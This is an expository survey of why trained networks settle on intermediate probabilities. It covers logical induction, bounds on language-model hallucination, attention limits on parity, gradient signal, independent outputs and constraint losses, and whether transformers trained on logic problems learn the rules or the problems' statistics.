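The Rudin–Shapiro result is the most impressive because symbols in that sequence are uncorrelated at every distance. Simple frequencies can't predict the sequence, so the network must have learned something much closer to the rule. But the researchers measured only its predictions, which don't show how the network computes them.

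The result for primes is weaker than it looks. The network's loss of 0.28 bits is clearly better than the 0.37 bits from a prediction based only on how rare primes are at that point. But ruling out large even numbers would reduce that loss to about 0.30 bits, and ruling out multiples of three as well would reduce it to about 0.25. The network's loss lies between these two, so its performance is far from what the definition of a prime would allow.

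The network also did worse than an exact rule on numerals. After 8,192 examples of choosing the larger of two three-digit numbers, it was right 97% of the time when one number was half the other, but only 68% of the time when they differed by a fifteenth. Comparing the digits from left to right would give the correct answer every time.

The network never predicted the digits of pi better than a coin toss would. The researchers explain that the digits are computable but that a learner cannot infer the rule from earlier digits. This is true of a learner with this network's priors, but one whose candidates included a program for pi could recognise the sequence within a few dozen digits and then predict the rest, if it had time to run the program.

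### An answer that costs too much to compute

We may know a rule but not have computed its result. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, imagine a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. The output may depend on a coin toss that we didn't see, or on whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd or even. We would have to look at the coin to learn the output in the first case, but in the second we can calculate it from what we already know.

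Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about what follows from what we accept, because it requires a probability of 1 for every such consequence. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) points out that the usual axioms of arithmetic can prove the output of any computation that finishes. A fully consistent reasoner must therefore be certain of every such output, including digits of pi that nobody has time to calculate. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) had asked instead for an algorithm that gives each logical sentence a probability within a limited running time.

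*Logical Induction* replaces full consistency with a test based on a market. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true, and its price is the reasoner's probability for that sentence. A slow process keeps proving theorems while traders buy and sell at the current prices. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share a day, and once the proof arrived, each further share would bring a profit of 50 cents. The trader's gains would grow without limit, while the possible losses would stay limited. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices can't be exploited in this way by any trader whose strategy a computer can work out reasonably fast. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such an algorithm exists.

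For remote digits of pi, the result is the forecast that most people would give. If no fast method can predict them, a logical inductor learns to give about 10% to "this digit is a 7". At a lasting price of 15 cents, a trader who kept selling shares would earn about five cents each on average. Any particular digit eventually goes to 0 or 1, once the reasoner has had time to calculate it. (The 87,653rd digit is easy for a modern computer, so the formal example uses positions that become remote extremely quickly.)

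The inductor can still learn how uncertain sentences are related. If exactly one of two sentences is true, it learns to give them probabilities that add up to 1. If exactly three out of seven are true, it learns to give them probabilities that add up to 3, even while it can't determine which three are true. Similarly, let a and b be the parities of two remote digits, and let y be their XOR. The inductor should give probability 1/2 to each bit being 1, but almost 1 to the sentence "y = a XOR b". The probability of y alone wouldn't distinguish the inductor from a learner that hasn't learned the XOR relation, since both would give 1/2.

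Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical", and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is. Their work shows that 10% can be a rational forecast for a fixed digit, but doesn't explain how a trained network arrives at such a forecast.

Language models become less uncertain as they write out a solution. Grünefeld and colleagues measured this in five small models, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, on school mathematics and simple logic problems. The entropy of the next-token prediction fell as the solution progressed, and it fell more steeply when the final answer was right. Using the shape of the entropy curve and similar curves, a simple classifier could rank a correct solution above an incorrect one up to 81% of the time on the mathematics problems, where guessing would give 50%. On the logic problems, it did little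 better than guessing for two of the models.

The entropy of a single model's forecast counts as aleatoric (irreducible) uncertainty under the usual formula, yet some of it disappears when the model writes more text about the same question. We would expect this if part of the entropy came from unfinished calculation, but it isn't proof, because a few lines of text can also make an answer easier to predict without helping to work it out.

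### Facts without a pattern

Some facts can't be worked out from other facts, however long a learner thinks. If a learner has never seen a stranger's birthday, the correct forecast is roughly 1/365 for each date and 1/2 for the first half of the year. Seeing ten million other people's birthdays would hardly change this. Although the forecast is correct, a program that picks a date from it at random and states it as fact will be wrong about 364 times out of 365.

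Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use this to derive a lower bound on how often a model invents things. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance. Similarly, Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if, for every probability z, the pieces of information it generates with probability z have an average probability of z in real text.

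Their bound applies to arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch and where. Let n be the number of training documents, each containing at most one such fact, and let M be the number of facts that occur exactly once, divided by n. With a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

M estimates how often the next real document would contain a fact that isn't in the training data. A calibrated model must assign about that much total probability to unseen statements. Most of it goes to falsehoods, because the model can't distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, and there are far more false ones. Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of all posts about lunch report something that occurs only once. With a million documents, a million possible falsehoods for each fact and perfect calibration, the bound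 is 0.5 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 49%.

Kalai and Vempala's bound doesn't cover facts that follow a rule, such as 572 < 120523, and they see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate these. They say much the same about the titles of published articles, which usually appear in many places, so invented references must have other causes. They also deny that hallucination is inevitable, since training after the main phase can reduce it, though this makes the model less well calibrated.

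Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". They compare generating text with the simpler task of classifying statements as valid or invalid. Any language model can be used as a classifier by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. The classifier is tested on a set that is half valid statements and half random errors. The rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier, minus two corrections that are small when falsehoods greatly outnumber truths and the model is well calibrated. For facts with no pattern, the model classifies little better than chance, so this lower bound is high. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, we should expect a model that has just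 finished its main training to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

A model can avoid all errors by always saying "I don't know", or by repeating error-free training documents word for word, but neither approach models the distribution of text well. Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer scores one point and everything else scores zero, a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" always scores zero. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with instructions to give it only if known, and got three different wrong dates. The same model also counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Because a rule determines the letter count, the argument about arbitrary facts does not explain this error.

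In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) examine the 2023 bound and find that innovation, rather than calibration, is the essential condition. They define innovation as how often a model produces statements that were not in its training data. A model can't hallucinate without innovation, and under the assumptions of the original argument, a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate. Giving up calibration therefore doesn't solve the problem if the model keeps producing new statements about arbitrary facts. They also note that one version of the bound, which rests on fewer assumptions, becomes uninformative once the training data are large enough, a weakness their own version avoids.

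The framework's definition of a fact is a more basic difficulty. A statement is a fact if the source of the training data could have produced it, and a hallucination otherwise. Das and Srivastava point out that this definition doesn't depend on whether the statement is true in the ordinary sense. A correct new theorem would count as a hallucination if the source could never have produced it.

The bound's central assumption is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. This is why it doesn't contradict Kleinberg and Mullainathan's proof that a learner can always generate new valid strings. In their integer example, the learner can work out from the numbers seen so far which new ones are safe to generate, but it can't infer a fourth person's birthday from three others. Real text contains both predictable and unpredictable facts, and Kalai and Vempala accept that a model may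 hallucinate less about people who eat the same lunch every day.

### What a forecast of 1/2 says about the rule

If a learner sees only a, we can't tell from its forecast of 1/2 whether it has learned the XOR rule or only that y equals 1 in half of all cases. We can find out by also giving it b. If it has learned the rule, its forecast will change to 0 or 1 immediately; otherwise, it will need new examples.

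Each of the other reasons for uncertainty can be tested differently. If a learner is unsure whether the rule is XOR or OR, one example that distinguishes the two, with 10% label noise, should raise its probability for the observed label from 1/2 to 0.82. If the learner is uncertain because the calculation is long, extra computing time should help without any new data. If it doesn't know a stranger's birthday, one mention should settle that birthday and leave everyone else's just as uncertain.

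Forecasts such as 0.7 are just as ambiguous. They may reflect noise, an average over rules, or a statistical feature, which is a summary of the problem that correlates with the answer but doesn't determine it.

Calibration doesn't show that an intermediate probability is correct either. Suppose a learner sees both a and b, has had many noise-free examples of all four pairs and needs only one step to compute XOR. If it still answers 1/2 every time, it is perfectly calibrated, since y is 1 in half of the rows. But 1/2 is the wrong answer here, because none of the reasons above applies and the learner's loss is one bit per row when it could be zero.

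Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, require more than a correct forecast. By their definition, a machine has learned a probability only if its estimate converges to the true value and the machine can prove that it will, using its records and no general assumptions about the data. A learner that sees only a and settles on 1/2 by counting would meet the first condition but not the second. It would not have learned the probability in their sense, but 1/2 would still be its best forecast.

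## When does a network stay at an intermediate probability although its input settles the answer?

If a network sees both a and b and has trained on plenty of examples, 1/2 is the wrong forecast for y. Trained networks still make such forecasts, or drift back towards them as their inputs get longer. The cause may be the output formula, how the network combines its inputs, or the loss, and fixing one of these usually doesn't fix the others.

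### Certainty needs infinite log-odds

The last layer of a network produces an unbounded number s. For a yes-or-no question, the network turns it into a probability with

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Solving for s gives ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds. Log-odds of 0, 2.2, and 6.9 correspond to probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, and 0.999. No finite value gives a probability of exactly 1. Language models use softmax, which extends the formula for p to many options and gives every token some probability, including tokens that the rules forbid.

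Training closes the remaining gap slowly. If the right answer is 1, the slope of log loss with respect to s is −(1 − p), using natural logarithms, so the updates shrink as p approaches 1. If training could adjust s directly with a constant learning rate, the error 1 − p would eventually shrink in inverse proportion to training time. Reaching an error of one in a million would then take about a thousand times as long as reaching one in a thousand.

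An error probability of 0.001 is hardly intermediate, and it adds only 0.0014 bits to the loss. But a long output takes many steps, and one wrong step can make the whole output invalid. If each of n steps goes wrong independently with probability ε, the output is valid with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is 0.37 for ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000. Raising that to 0.9 would require an ε of about 0.0001. Real errors need not be independent, and if they are concentrated in a few difficult outputs, far more than 37% of outputs will be valid.

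Taking the most probable token instead of drawing one at random makes a probability of 0.999 as good as 1 when the rules allow only one continuation. This doesn't help much when many outputs are valid and we want the full range. Constrained decoding is another remedy. A separate checker removes the forbidden tokens before each draw and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This requires someone to know the rule and be able to test it on an unfinished output.

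A program can exclude an output altogether, because an "if" statement doesn't use log-odds. In *Stochastic Summaries*, Stanek and Murali (2026) compared such programs with transformers. Their search procedure takes a set of example trees (nested structures, such as a formula split into its parts) and looks for a short program with random choices that would be likely to generate them. They also trained two transformers on the same 10 to 300 examples, one from scratch and one that had first trained on 10,000 random trees of the right type. The real-world examples were regular expressions (search patterns for text) and database queries to Wikidata.

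| Share of valid samples | Synthesised program | Transformer from scratch | Transformer pretrained on random trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 51–54% | 0.3–5% | 10–24% |
| Database queries | 40–48% | 0–2% | 3–21% |

The programs did best on local rules. A regular expression can specify between m and n repeats, where m must not exceed n. With 300 examples, the programs broke this rule in 0.5% of cases, compared with 9.3% and 30.7% for the two transformers. The programs did worse on rules that connect distant parts of an expression. Of their references back to earlier groups, 77% pointed to a group that wasn't closed yet, compared with 25–39% for the transformers.

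Stanek and Murali found the same split on data from 21 generators they wrote themselves. On sorted lists and similar structures, 20% of the programs' new samples broke the rules after 300 examples, compared with 34% and 42% for the transformers. But when every node had to contain a total for the part of the tree below it, the programs failed 89% of the time and the transformers 56% and 77%. The programs write each node before the part below it, so there is nothing to count yet when they write the total.

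The ability to assign a probability of zero also has a drawback. After only ten examples, the programs gave zero probability to 7–12% of valid test trees from these generators, so their log loss on each of those trees was infinite. A transformer can't assign a probability of zero, because its log-odds are finite.

We can learn little from these comparisons about how much harm finite log-odds do, because the transformers had so few examples. When Stanek and Murali trained a transformer on the full collection of over 100,000 trees, it produced valid regular expressions 99.6% of the time and valid queries 96.6% of the time, without constrained decoding. If a query took 100 tokens, the 96.6% would correspond to an error rate of about 0.00035 per token. Most of the transformers' violations in the table therefore came from a lack of data, and finite log-odds can account for a few percent at most.

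### Attention averages over the input

Transformers have a more specific problem with long inputs. At each position, an attention head scores every position in the input, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and takes a weighted average of the vectors at those positions. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) worked out how this averaging affects a single symbol's influence.

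Suppose all scores lie between −A and A. In an input of n symbols, no weight can then exceed e^(2A)/(n − 1), so changing one symbol moves the average by at most a constant divided by n. The change also reaches the output indirectly, through other positions that attended to the same symbol. But each of those has moved only by a constant over n as well, and averaging them doesn't add up to more. The remaining steps in each layer are smooth and multiply the change by at most a fixed factor. For any given network, the influence of one symbol on the final output therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n. (The symbol at the output position itself is an exception.)

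Parity extends XOR to many bits, and flipping any one of them changes the answer. If a string has an odd number of 1s, a correct network must give it positive log-odds, and must give negative log-odds to the same string with one bit flipped. The two values differ by at most a constant divided by the string length n, so both must be close to zero when n is large. At log-odds of 0.01, the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.5025, and its loss is 0.993 bits, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss. Hahn proves that the loss on parity approaches chance level as strings get longer. He also shows that for strings with two kinds of nested brackets, the loss stays above the best possible value by a fixed amount.

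Both results concern a fixed network and ever longer inputs. Hahn points out that a transformer can handle all inputs up to any chosen maximum length, but it needs more layers, more heads or larger parameters as that maximum rises. A recurrent network, which reads symbols one by one and updates a memory, can compute parity on longer inputs without growing, because each 1 can flip the memory between two states.

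Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer transformer by hand that computes parity correctly at every length. The first layer weights all positions equally, which yields k/n, where k is the number of 1s and n is the input length. The network uses this to mark position k. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even ones. The network subtracts one head's result from the other's, and the sign of the difference shows whether k is odd.

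When n is even, the size of this difference is 2 tanh(c)/n², where c sets how strongly the heads favour their positions and tanh(c) is always below 1. For n = 100, the log-odds are below 0.0002, so the probability is below 0.50005. Chiang and Cholak tested the network on strings of up to 1,000 bits and found that it made no mistakes, but its loss approached 1 bit per string.

Their repair uses layer normalisation, a standard component that subtracts the mean from a list of activations and divides by the standard deviation. If the list consists of s, −s and zeros, the result keeps the sign of s but has a fixed size, however small s was. Multiplying it by a large enough constant then brings the probability as close to 1 as we like. But real implementations add a small number to the variance to avoid dividing by almost zero. If that number is 0.00001, one normalisation step enlarges a small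 value by a factor of at most 316, so for long enough strings s shrinks so much that the result is again too small to bring the probability close to 1.

A different repair, multiplying attention scores by the logarithm of the input's length, works when the answer depends on one position, such as whether a string begins with a 1. If a head gives the first of 1,000 positions a score of 1 and every other position a score of 0, the first gets only 0.3% of the weight. Scaling the scores raises this to just over half, and it stays there however long the input is. When Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on strings of length 10 and tested them on strings of length 1,000, an ordinary transformer did little better than guessing, while one with scaled scores was always right. Scaling also improved machine translation somewhat when the test sentences were longer than any in training.

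Neither repair made parity learnable in any of the many settings tested. In the hand-built network, slight changes to the one parameter that computes k/n made the loss swing up and down, so training would have trouble finding the right value.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this with average sensitivity, which is the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. For inputs of n bits, it is n for parity, about √n for a majority vote, and 1 for "does the string begin with a 1?". They prove that a transformer whose average sensitivity grows in proportion to n is at an isolated point among the possible parameter settings. On long inputs, a tiny random change to its parameters will usually turn it into a much less sensitive function. If the two answers are written as −1 and 1, the average squared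 change this causes in the output for parity is about 1 or more. An output of 0, halfway between the answers, would give a squared change of exactly 1.

Hahn and Rofin measured how much the output changed when they added small random numbers to the parameters. The change grew with string length for parity but barely grew for the less sensitive functions. They also trained transformers to compute parity at length 25. Across 39 successful runs, the loss dropped suddenly at the same moment as the sensitivity to parameter changes jumped. Chiang and Cholak's failure therefore doesn't mean that parity is impossible to learn at moderate lengths. The theorem describes the shape of the loss for very long inputs but doesn't predict which path training will take.

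Transformers with enough layers can compute parity, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the problem either. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) prove that one layer can't compute parity, because the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer grows only roughly like √n, where n is the input length. Two layers can, and four are enough even with ordinary soft attention, no layer normalisation and a position code that doesn't depend on the input's length. Under their definition, an answer is correct if it has the highest probability, however small its lead, so this result is compatible with forecasts very close to 1/2.

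### A gradient that hardly depends on the target

Training can also fail to learn parity for a reason unrelated to attention. Suppose the label is the parity of an unknown subset of n input bits, and each bit is a fair coin toss. There are 2^n possible subsets. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah argued in 2017 that the gradient, the list of slopes that training uses to adjust the parameters, contains almost no information about which subset is correct.

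To see why, let g(x) be the amount by which the log-odds for input x respond to one particular parameter. Let h(x) be 1 if the label is 1, and −1 if the label is 0. The slope of log loss for that parameter is

average of (p(x) − 1/2) g(x) − 1/2 × average of h(x) g(x)

Only the part with h depends on the target. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the average of their product is zero, which makes them perpendicular, like coordinate axes. By Pythagoras' theorem, if we square the average of h(x)g(x) for each of the 2^n parities h and add up the results, we get the average of g(x)². For a typical target, the average of h(x)g(x) is therefore only about 1/√(2^n) times the size of g.

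With 30 bits, the target's contribution to the slope is 1/32,768. A training step estimates the slope from a batch of m examples, with a random error of roughly 1/√m in the same units. A single step would therefore need about a billion examples before the target's contribution stood out from the noise.

The part of the gradient without h is exactly what coin-toss labels would produce, so it pushes every forecast towards 1/2. The network settles there, with a loss of one bit, or 0.693 nats, the unit most training software reports.

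Each example is an equation about the unknown subset, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. If the labels contain no errors, slightly more than 30 examples usually determine a subset of 30 bits, and a computer can solve the equations by ordinary elimination almost instantly. So if a network still forecasts 1/2 after a million examples, the training method has failed to use information that the examples contain.

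The argument is about the average over all possible targets, so a network whose structure suits one of them may still learn it easily. Hahn and Rofin note that recurrent networks learn the parity of all bits without difficulty, and the transformers that learned it at length 25 presumably benefited from a similar fit.

Parities of a few bits are also an exception. There are only 4,060 ways to choose three bits out of 30, so the same reasoning allows a typical signal of up to 1/64 the size of g, which a few thousand examples can reveal. Hahn and Rofin cite experiments in which transformers learned such parities well. Two input bits have only four subsets, so the obstacle disappears for their XOR.

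Training on partial parities splits a long problem into short steps. The network outputs the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on. Each new value is the XOR of the previous value and one input bit, so no step depends on more than two bits. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer this way and found that small changes to its parameters did little harm even at lengths of around 300. The method also works for the averaging problem, since each step has low sensitivity.

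When the network writes out the steps, errors compound again. Suppose it draws each partial parity at random from its forecast and gets it wrong with probability 0.001. After 1,000 steps, the chance that every step was right is 0.37. The final answer is right more often, because two errors cancel, but its chance of being right is still only (1 + 0.998^1000)/2, or about 0.57. Taking the more probable value at every step avoids this.

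### Separate outputs can't express "exactly one of two"

Now suppose the network outputs two bits for the same input instead of a single answer, with probability p that the first is 1 and probability q that the second is 1. Half of the examples for this input are 10 and the other half are 01. The input settles that exactly one bit is 1, but not which one.

If the network treats the bits as independent, its expected loss is

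1/2 × [−log p − log(1 − q)] + 1/2 × [−log(1 − p) − log q]

The terms with p and the terms with q can be minimized separately, and both minimums are at 1/2. Each forecast is correct on its own, but sampling the bits independently gives 00, 01, 10 and 11 with equal probability, so half of the samples break the rule. The loss is 2 bits, which is 1 bit more than the entropy of the data, and neither more examples nor a larger network will remove the extra bit. In the three-bit example, a network that produced a, b and y separately would also break the XOR rule in half of its samples.

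One remedy is a single output that assigns a probability to each combination of bits, but n bits then need 2^n probabilities. Another, which needs fewer probabilities, is to produce the bits in sequence, as language models do with tokens, and let each bit depend on the ones already drawn. Once the first bit is 1, the second can be 0 with near certainty.

A constraint layer is a third option. It multiplies the separate probabilities as before, sets the result to zero for every combination that breaks the rule, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. With p = q = 1/2, only 10 and 01 remain, at 1/2 each, which is correct. But somebody has to supply the rule, and rescaling can take a lot of computation when there are many outputs.

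van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, study what happens when the network has a rule but no labelled examples. Their field combines neural networks with logical rules. A common training method there is the semantic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the outputs satisfy the rule.

The main example is a network that classifies images of a traffic light and must not report red and green at the same time. If the network gives the two lights independent probabilities p and q of being on, the probability of satisfying the rule is 1 − pq. The loss reaches zero only when p or q is 0, so training drives the probability of one light to 0, although the rule provides no evidence about which light is off. A network with a joint output could satisfy the rule perfectly and still spread its probability over "red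 only", "green only" and "neither".

van Krieken and colleagues prove a general version of this. Independent outputs minimise the semantic loss if and only if the outputs that are already at 0 or 1 guarantee the rule by themselves. For "exactly one of two", fixing a single bit guarantees nothing, so the only minima are 10 and 01 with full certainty. Equal numbers of both examples push independent outputs to 1/2, and the semantic loss pushes them to an arbitrary choice. Neither can produce an even mix of 10 and 01.

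### A constraint loss with no slope at 1/2

For "exactly one of two", the semantic loss is

L = −log(p(1 − q) + q(1 − p))

Its slope is zero at p = q = 1/2, so a network that starts there gets no signal from it, even though it breaks the rule half of the time. To see what kind of point this is, write p = 1/2 + u and q = 1/2 + v. The expression inside the logarithm becomes 1/2 − 2uv, and for small u and v

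L ≈ log 2 + 4uv

The loss is higher than at the centre if u and v have the same sign, and lower if they have opposite signs. The centre is therefore a saddle point, and a small push in the right direction is enough to leave it. If training adjusts the two log-odds directly with a learning rate of 0.1, the difference between them grows by about 2.5% per step and takes roughly 190 steps to grow from 0.01 to 1. Since networks start from random parameters, they will rarely stay at this saddle for long.

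The exception is a network whose design forces p and q to be equal, for instance because the same parameters produce both outputs from the same information. The probability of keeping the rule is then 2p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2, so pushing the network away from that point or training it further will not help. The designer has to give the two outputs something that distinguishes them.

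Labelled examples can also hold the outputs at the centre. Practitioners often add the semantic loss to ordinary log loss, with a weight λ. If the labels are again half 10 and half 01, log loss pulls both outputs towards 1/2 while the semantic loss pulls them apart. Near the centre, the curvature of the combined loss along the direction in which p rises and q falls is proportional to 1 − λ. Up to λ = 1, the outputs therefore stay at 1/2, as they would with log loss alone. At λ = 2, they settle at 0.79 and 0.21, with chance deciding which is higher, and a third of samples still break the rule, whereas a constraint layer would have solved this case exactly.

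### Exact rules in generated images

Similar failures appear in image generators. In *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, Han, Han and colleagues (2025) tested diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and then generate new ones by starting from pure noise. They drew simple training pictures in which two features followed both a coarse rule and an exact one, then measured 2,000 generated images of each kind.

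| Picture | Coarse rule | Exact rule | Fit to a straight line (R²) | R² with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, pole and shadow | Sun and shadow on opposite sides | Sun, top of pole and tip of shadow in line | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Two rectangles | Left one longer | Lengths in proportion to distances | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Two touching circles | Different sizes | One radius √2 times the other | 0.57 | 0.67 |
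| Two squares | Lower one larger | Lower one 1.5 times as wide | 0.79 | 0.84 |

R² would be 1 if the features always lay on a straight line, and the training images came very close to that. Between 25% and 42% of the generated images were unusable because something was missing. Only one of the rest broke a coarse rule, but the exact rules held only approximately. In the shadow task, ten images came within 1% of the correct ratio, which is a strict test for images 32 pixels wide, where one pixel can change a length by several percent. Larger training sets, higher resolution and other network designs didn't change the overall pattern.

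Han and colleagues attribute the failure to the training objective, and they prove that a simplified network can't learn an exact rule that links two patches of an image. But the network in their proof processes each patch separately, so it has the same defect as the separate outputs above. Their formula for the ideal solution satisfies the rule, and a network that takes in the whole image could in principle learn that solution. The proof therefore doesn't explain why the networks in the experiments, which combine information from across the image, failed to learn the rule exactly.

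Part of the answer may be simpler. Small errors rarely break a coarse rule, because it leaves a margin, but almost any error breaks an exact rule about lengths. Han and colleagues also tried guidance, in which a second network steers the generation. They trained this network to recognise pictures that obey the exact rule. Guidance helped a little (last column of the table), but the second network was right only 60–80% of the time, and training it required people who already knew the rule.

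### Which remedy fits which cause

In the first four rows of the table, an intermediate probability is the correct forecast. In the other five, a better forecast was available from the same information. "More computation" covers both longer training and more steps spent on an answer.

| Cause | More inputs | More data | More computation | Changed design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An input is missing | Yes | No | No | No |
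| Several rules fit the examples | No | Yes | No | Only by building in a preference for one rule |
| The answer takes too long to calculate | No | No | Yes | Only if it makes the calculation faster |
| The fact follows no pattern | Yes, if they state the fact | Yes, if they mention the fact | No | No |
| Log-odds are finite | No | Reduces the error | Reduces the error | Yes: exclude forbidden outputs |
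| Attention dilutes each symbol | No | No | Yes, if the network writes out partial results | Yes: normalise or rescale, though training may still fail |
| The gradient hardly depends on the target | Yes, if they include partial parities | Only in enormous amounts | Yes, with training on partial parities | Yes: solve the equations instead |
| Outputs are independent | No | No | No | Yes: joint or sequential outputs, or a constraint layer |
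| The constraint loss has no slope at 1/2 | No | Only if the labels favour one answer | Yes, after a small push, unless the outputs are tied | Yes: let the outputs differ |

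## Do networks trained on logic problems learn the rules or the statistics of the problems?

A partial solution to parity doesn't lower the log loss, but in most logic problems, simple properties such as the problem's length often correlate with the answer. A network can use these correlations to lower its loss substantially without applying any rules, so high accuracy alone doesn't show whether it has learned the rules or the correlations.

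### Following rules written in English

In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) trained a transformer on short passages of facts and rules in simple English. One passage contains the fact that Bob is big and the rules that big people are rough and all rough people are green. The network had to decide whether Bob is green. Any statement that didn't follow from the passage counted as false. Each test passage had its own facts and rules, so the network couldn't answer by remembering conclusions from training.

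The network, a pretrained language model called RoBERTa, answered 99% of the test questions correctly. It also did well on questions that needed longer proofs than those it had trained on. The question about Bob has depth 2, because its proof applies two rules in sequence. After training on questions up to depth 3, the network scored 97.6% at depth 5. Clark and colleagues concluded that transformers can reliably give the same answers as a formal reasoner, but they left open whether to call this reasoning.

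Some of their other results fit less well with that conclusion. When they deleted a sentence that a proof needed, the network's answer should have changed from true to false, but it did so only 81% of the time. On a hand-written set of rules about electrical circuits, the network trained on the deepest questions scored 76.7%, while one trained only up to depth 1 scored 97.5%. Almost all the failures involved a kind of question that was very rare in the training data.

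Another network was trained only on depth-0 questions, where the passage states every true fact. It learned to label every other statement false, which is always correct at that depth. At depth 5 it scored 11%, far worse than chance, because the correct answer to most questions there is "true". Its training examples fit two rules, "true if stated" and "true if provable", and the network had learned the first, which is simpler.

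### SimpleLogic and forward chaining

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network trained on logic problems learns the reasoning procedure itself. They invented a class of problems called SimpleLogic that contains little besides logic. Each problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150, and the adjectives have no meaning beyond being true or false of someone called Alice. A problem has up to four times as many rules as adjectives, and each rule has one to three conditions.

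Forward chaining solves every SimpleLogic problem. It starts with a list of the known facts. On each pass, it finds every rule whose conditions are all on the list, then adds those rules' conclusions. It stops when a pass adds nothing new, and any adjective not on the list is then false. For example, suppose the only fact is that Alice is kind, and the rules are "if kind, then calm" and "if kind and calm, then happy". The first pass adds "calm", the second adds "happy", and the third adds nothing.

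Zhang and colleagues used BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa with 12 layers. They proved that BERT can solve these problems by constructing suitable weights by hand. The first layer turns each rule into a standard format, and each later layer carries out one pass of forward chaining. Attention looks up each condition of a rule and returns a number between 0.8 and 1 if the condition is known to be true, and between 0 and 0.2 if not. The construction adds dummy conditions to shorter rules so that every rule has three. If all three hold, the numbers add up to at least 2.4, and if any of them fails, the sum is at most 2.2. The layer then computes

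10 × [max(0, sum − 2.3) − max(0, sum − 2.4)]

This value is exactly 1 when all the conditions hold and exactly 0 otherwise, so small errors don't build up from layer to layer. The hand-built network solved every problem up to depth 10. Its attention can be this selective because SimpleLogic limits the length of a problem, whereas Hahn's result about diluted attention concerns inputs that grow without limit.

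### Two ways to make up a problem

More than 99.99% of SimpleLogic problems have 30 adjectives and 120 rules, so drawing them uniformly at random would produce little variety. Zhang and colleagues used two other methods. Rules-first sampling picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, fills in the facts and rules at random, and runs forward chaining to find the answer. Labels-first sampling randomly labels each adjective true or false, then adds facts and rules consistent with those labels. The researchers used each method to generate 80,000 problems at every depth from 0 to 6.

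Forward chaining solves both kinds equally well, but BERT's accuracy depended heavily on which kind it had trained on:

| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Labels-first | Labels-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Labels-first | Rules-first | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
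| Both | Both | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Altered labels-first | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

BERT trained on rules-first problems solved 95.5% of new rules-first problems at depth 6 but only 57.3% of labels-first ones, where chance is 50%. Training on both kinds seemed to fix this, but accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2% when the researchers slightly altered the labels-first sampler so that problems tended to have more alternative proofs. They concluded that BERT had not learned to reason. That conclusion may be too strong for short proofs, since the network trained only on rules-first problems still solved 99.3% of labels-first problems at depth 2.

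The labels-first algorithm, as printed, can't produce every problem, although Zhang and colleagues say that both methods cover the whole problem space. It arranges the adjectives in layers and proves each derived adjective from the layer directly below, so it can't produce the example about Alice, where the only proof of "happy" combines a given fact with a conclusion drawn from that fact. Poor transfer is less surprising when the training method could never have produced some of the test problems. Rules-first sampling doesn't have this limitation, so the drop from 95.5% to 57.3% is better evidence than the failures in the other direction.

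### What the number of rules gives away

Adding a rule to a problem can make more adjectives provable but never fewer, so under almost any sampling method, problems with many rules are more likely to have the answer "true". Among the rules-first problems, 49.9% of those with 38 rules were true, compared with 92.7% of those with 80. Logic still determines the answer to each problem, but a network that only counted rules could give every problem with 80 rules a 0.927 probability of being true. This forecast would be calibrated, with a loss of only 0.38 bits on these problems.

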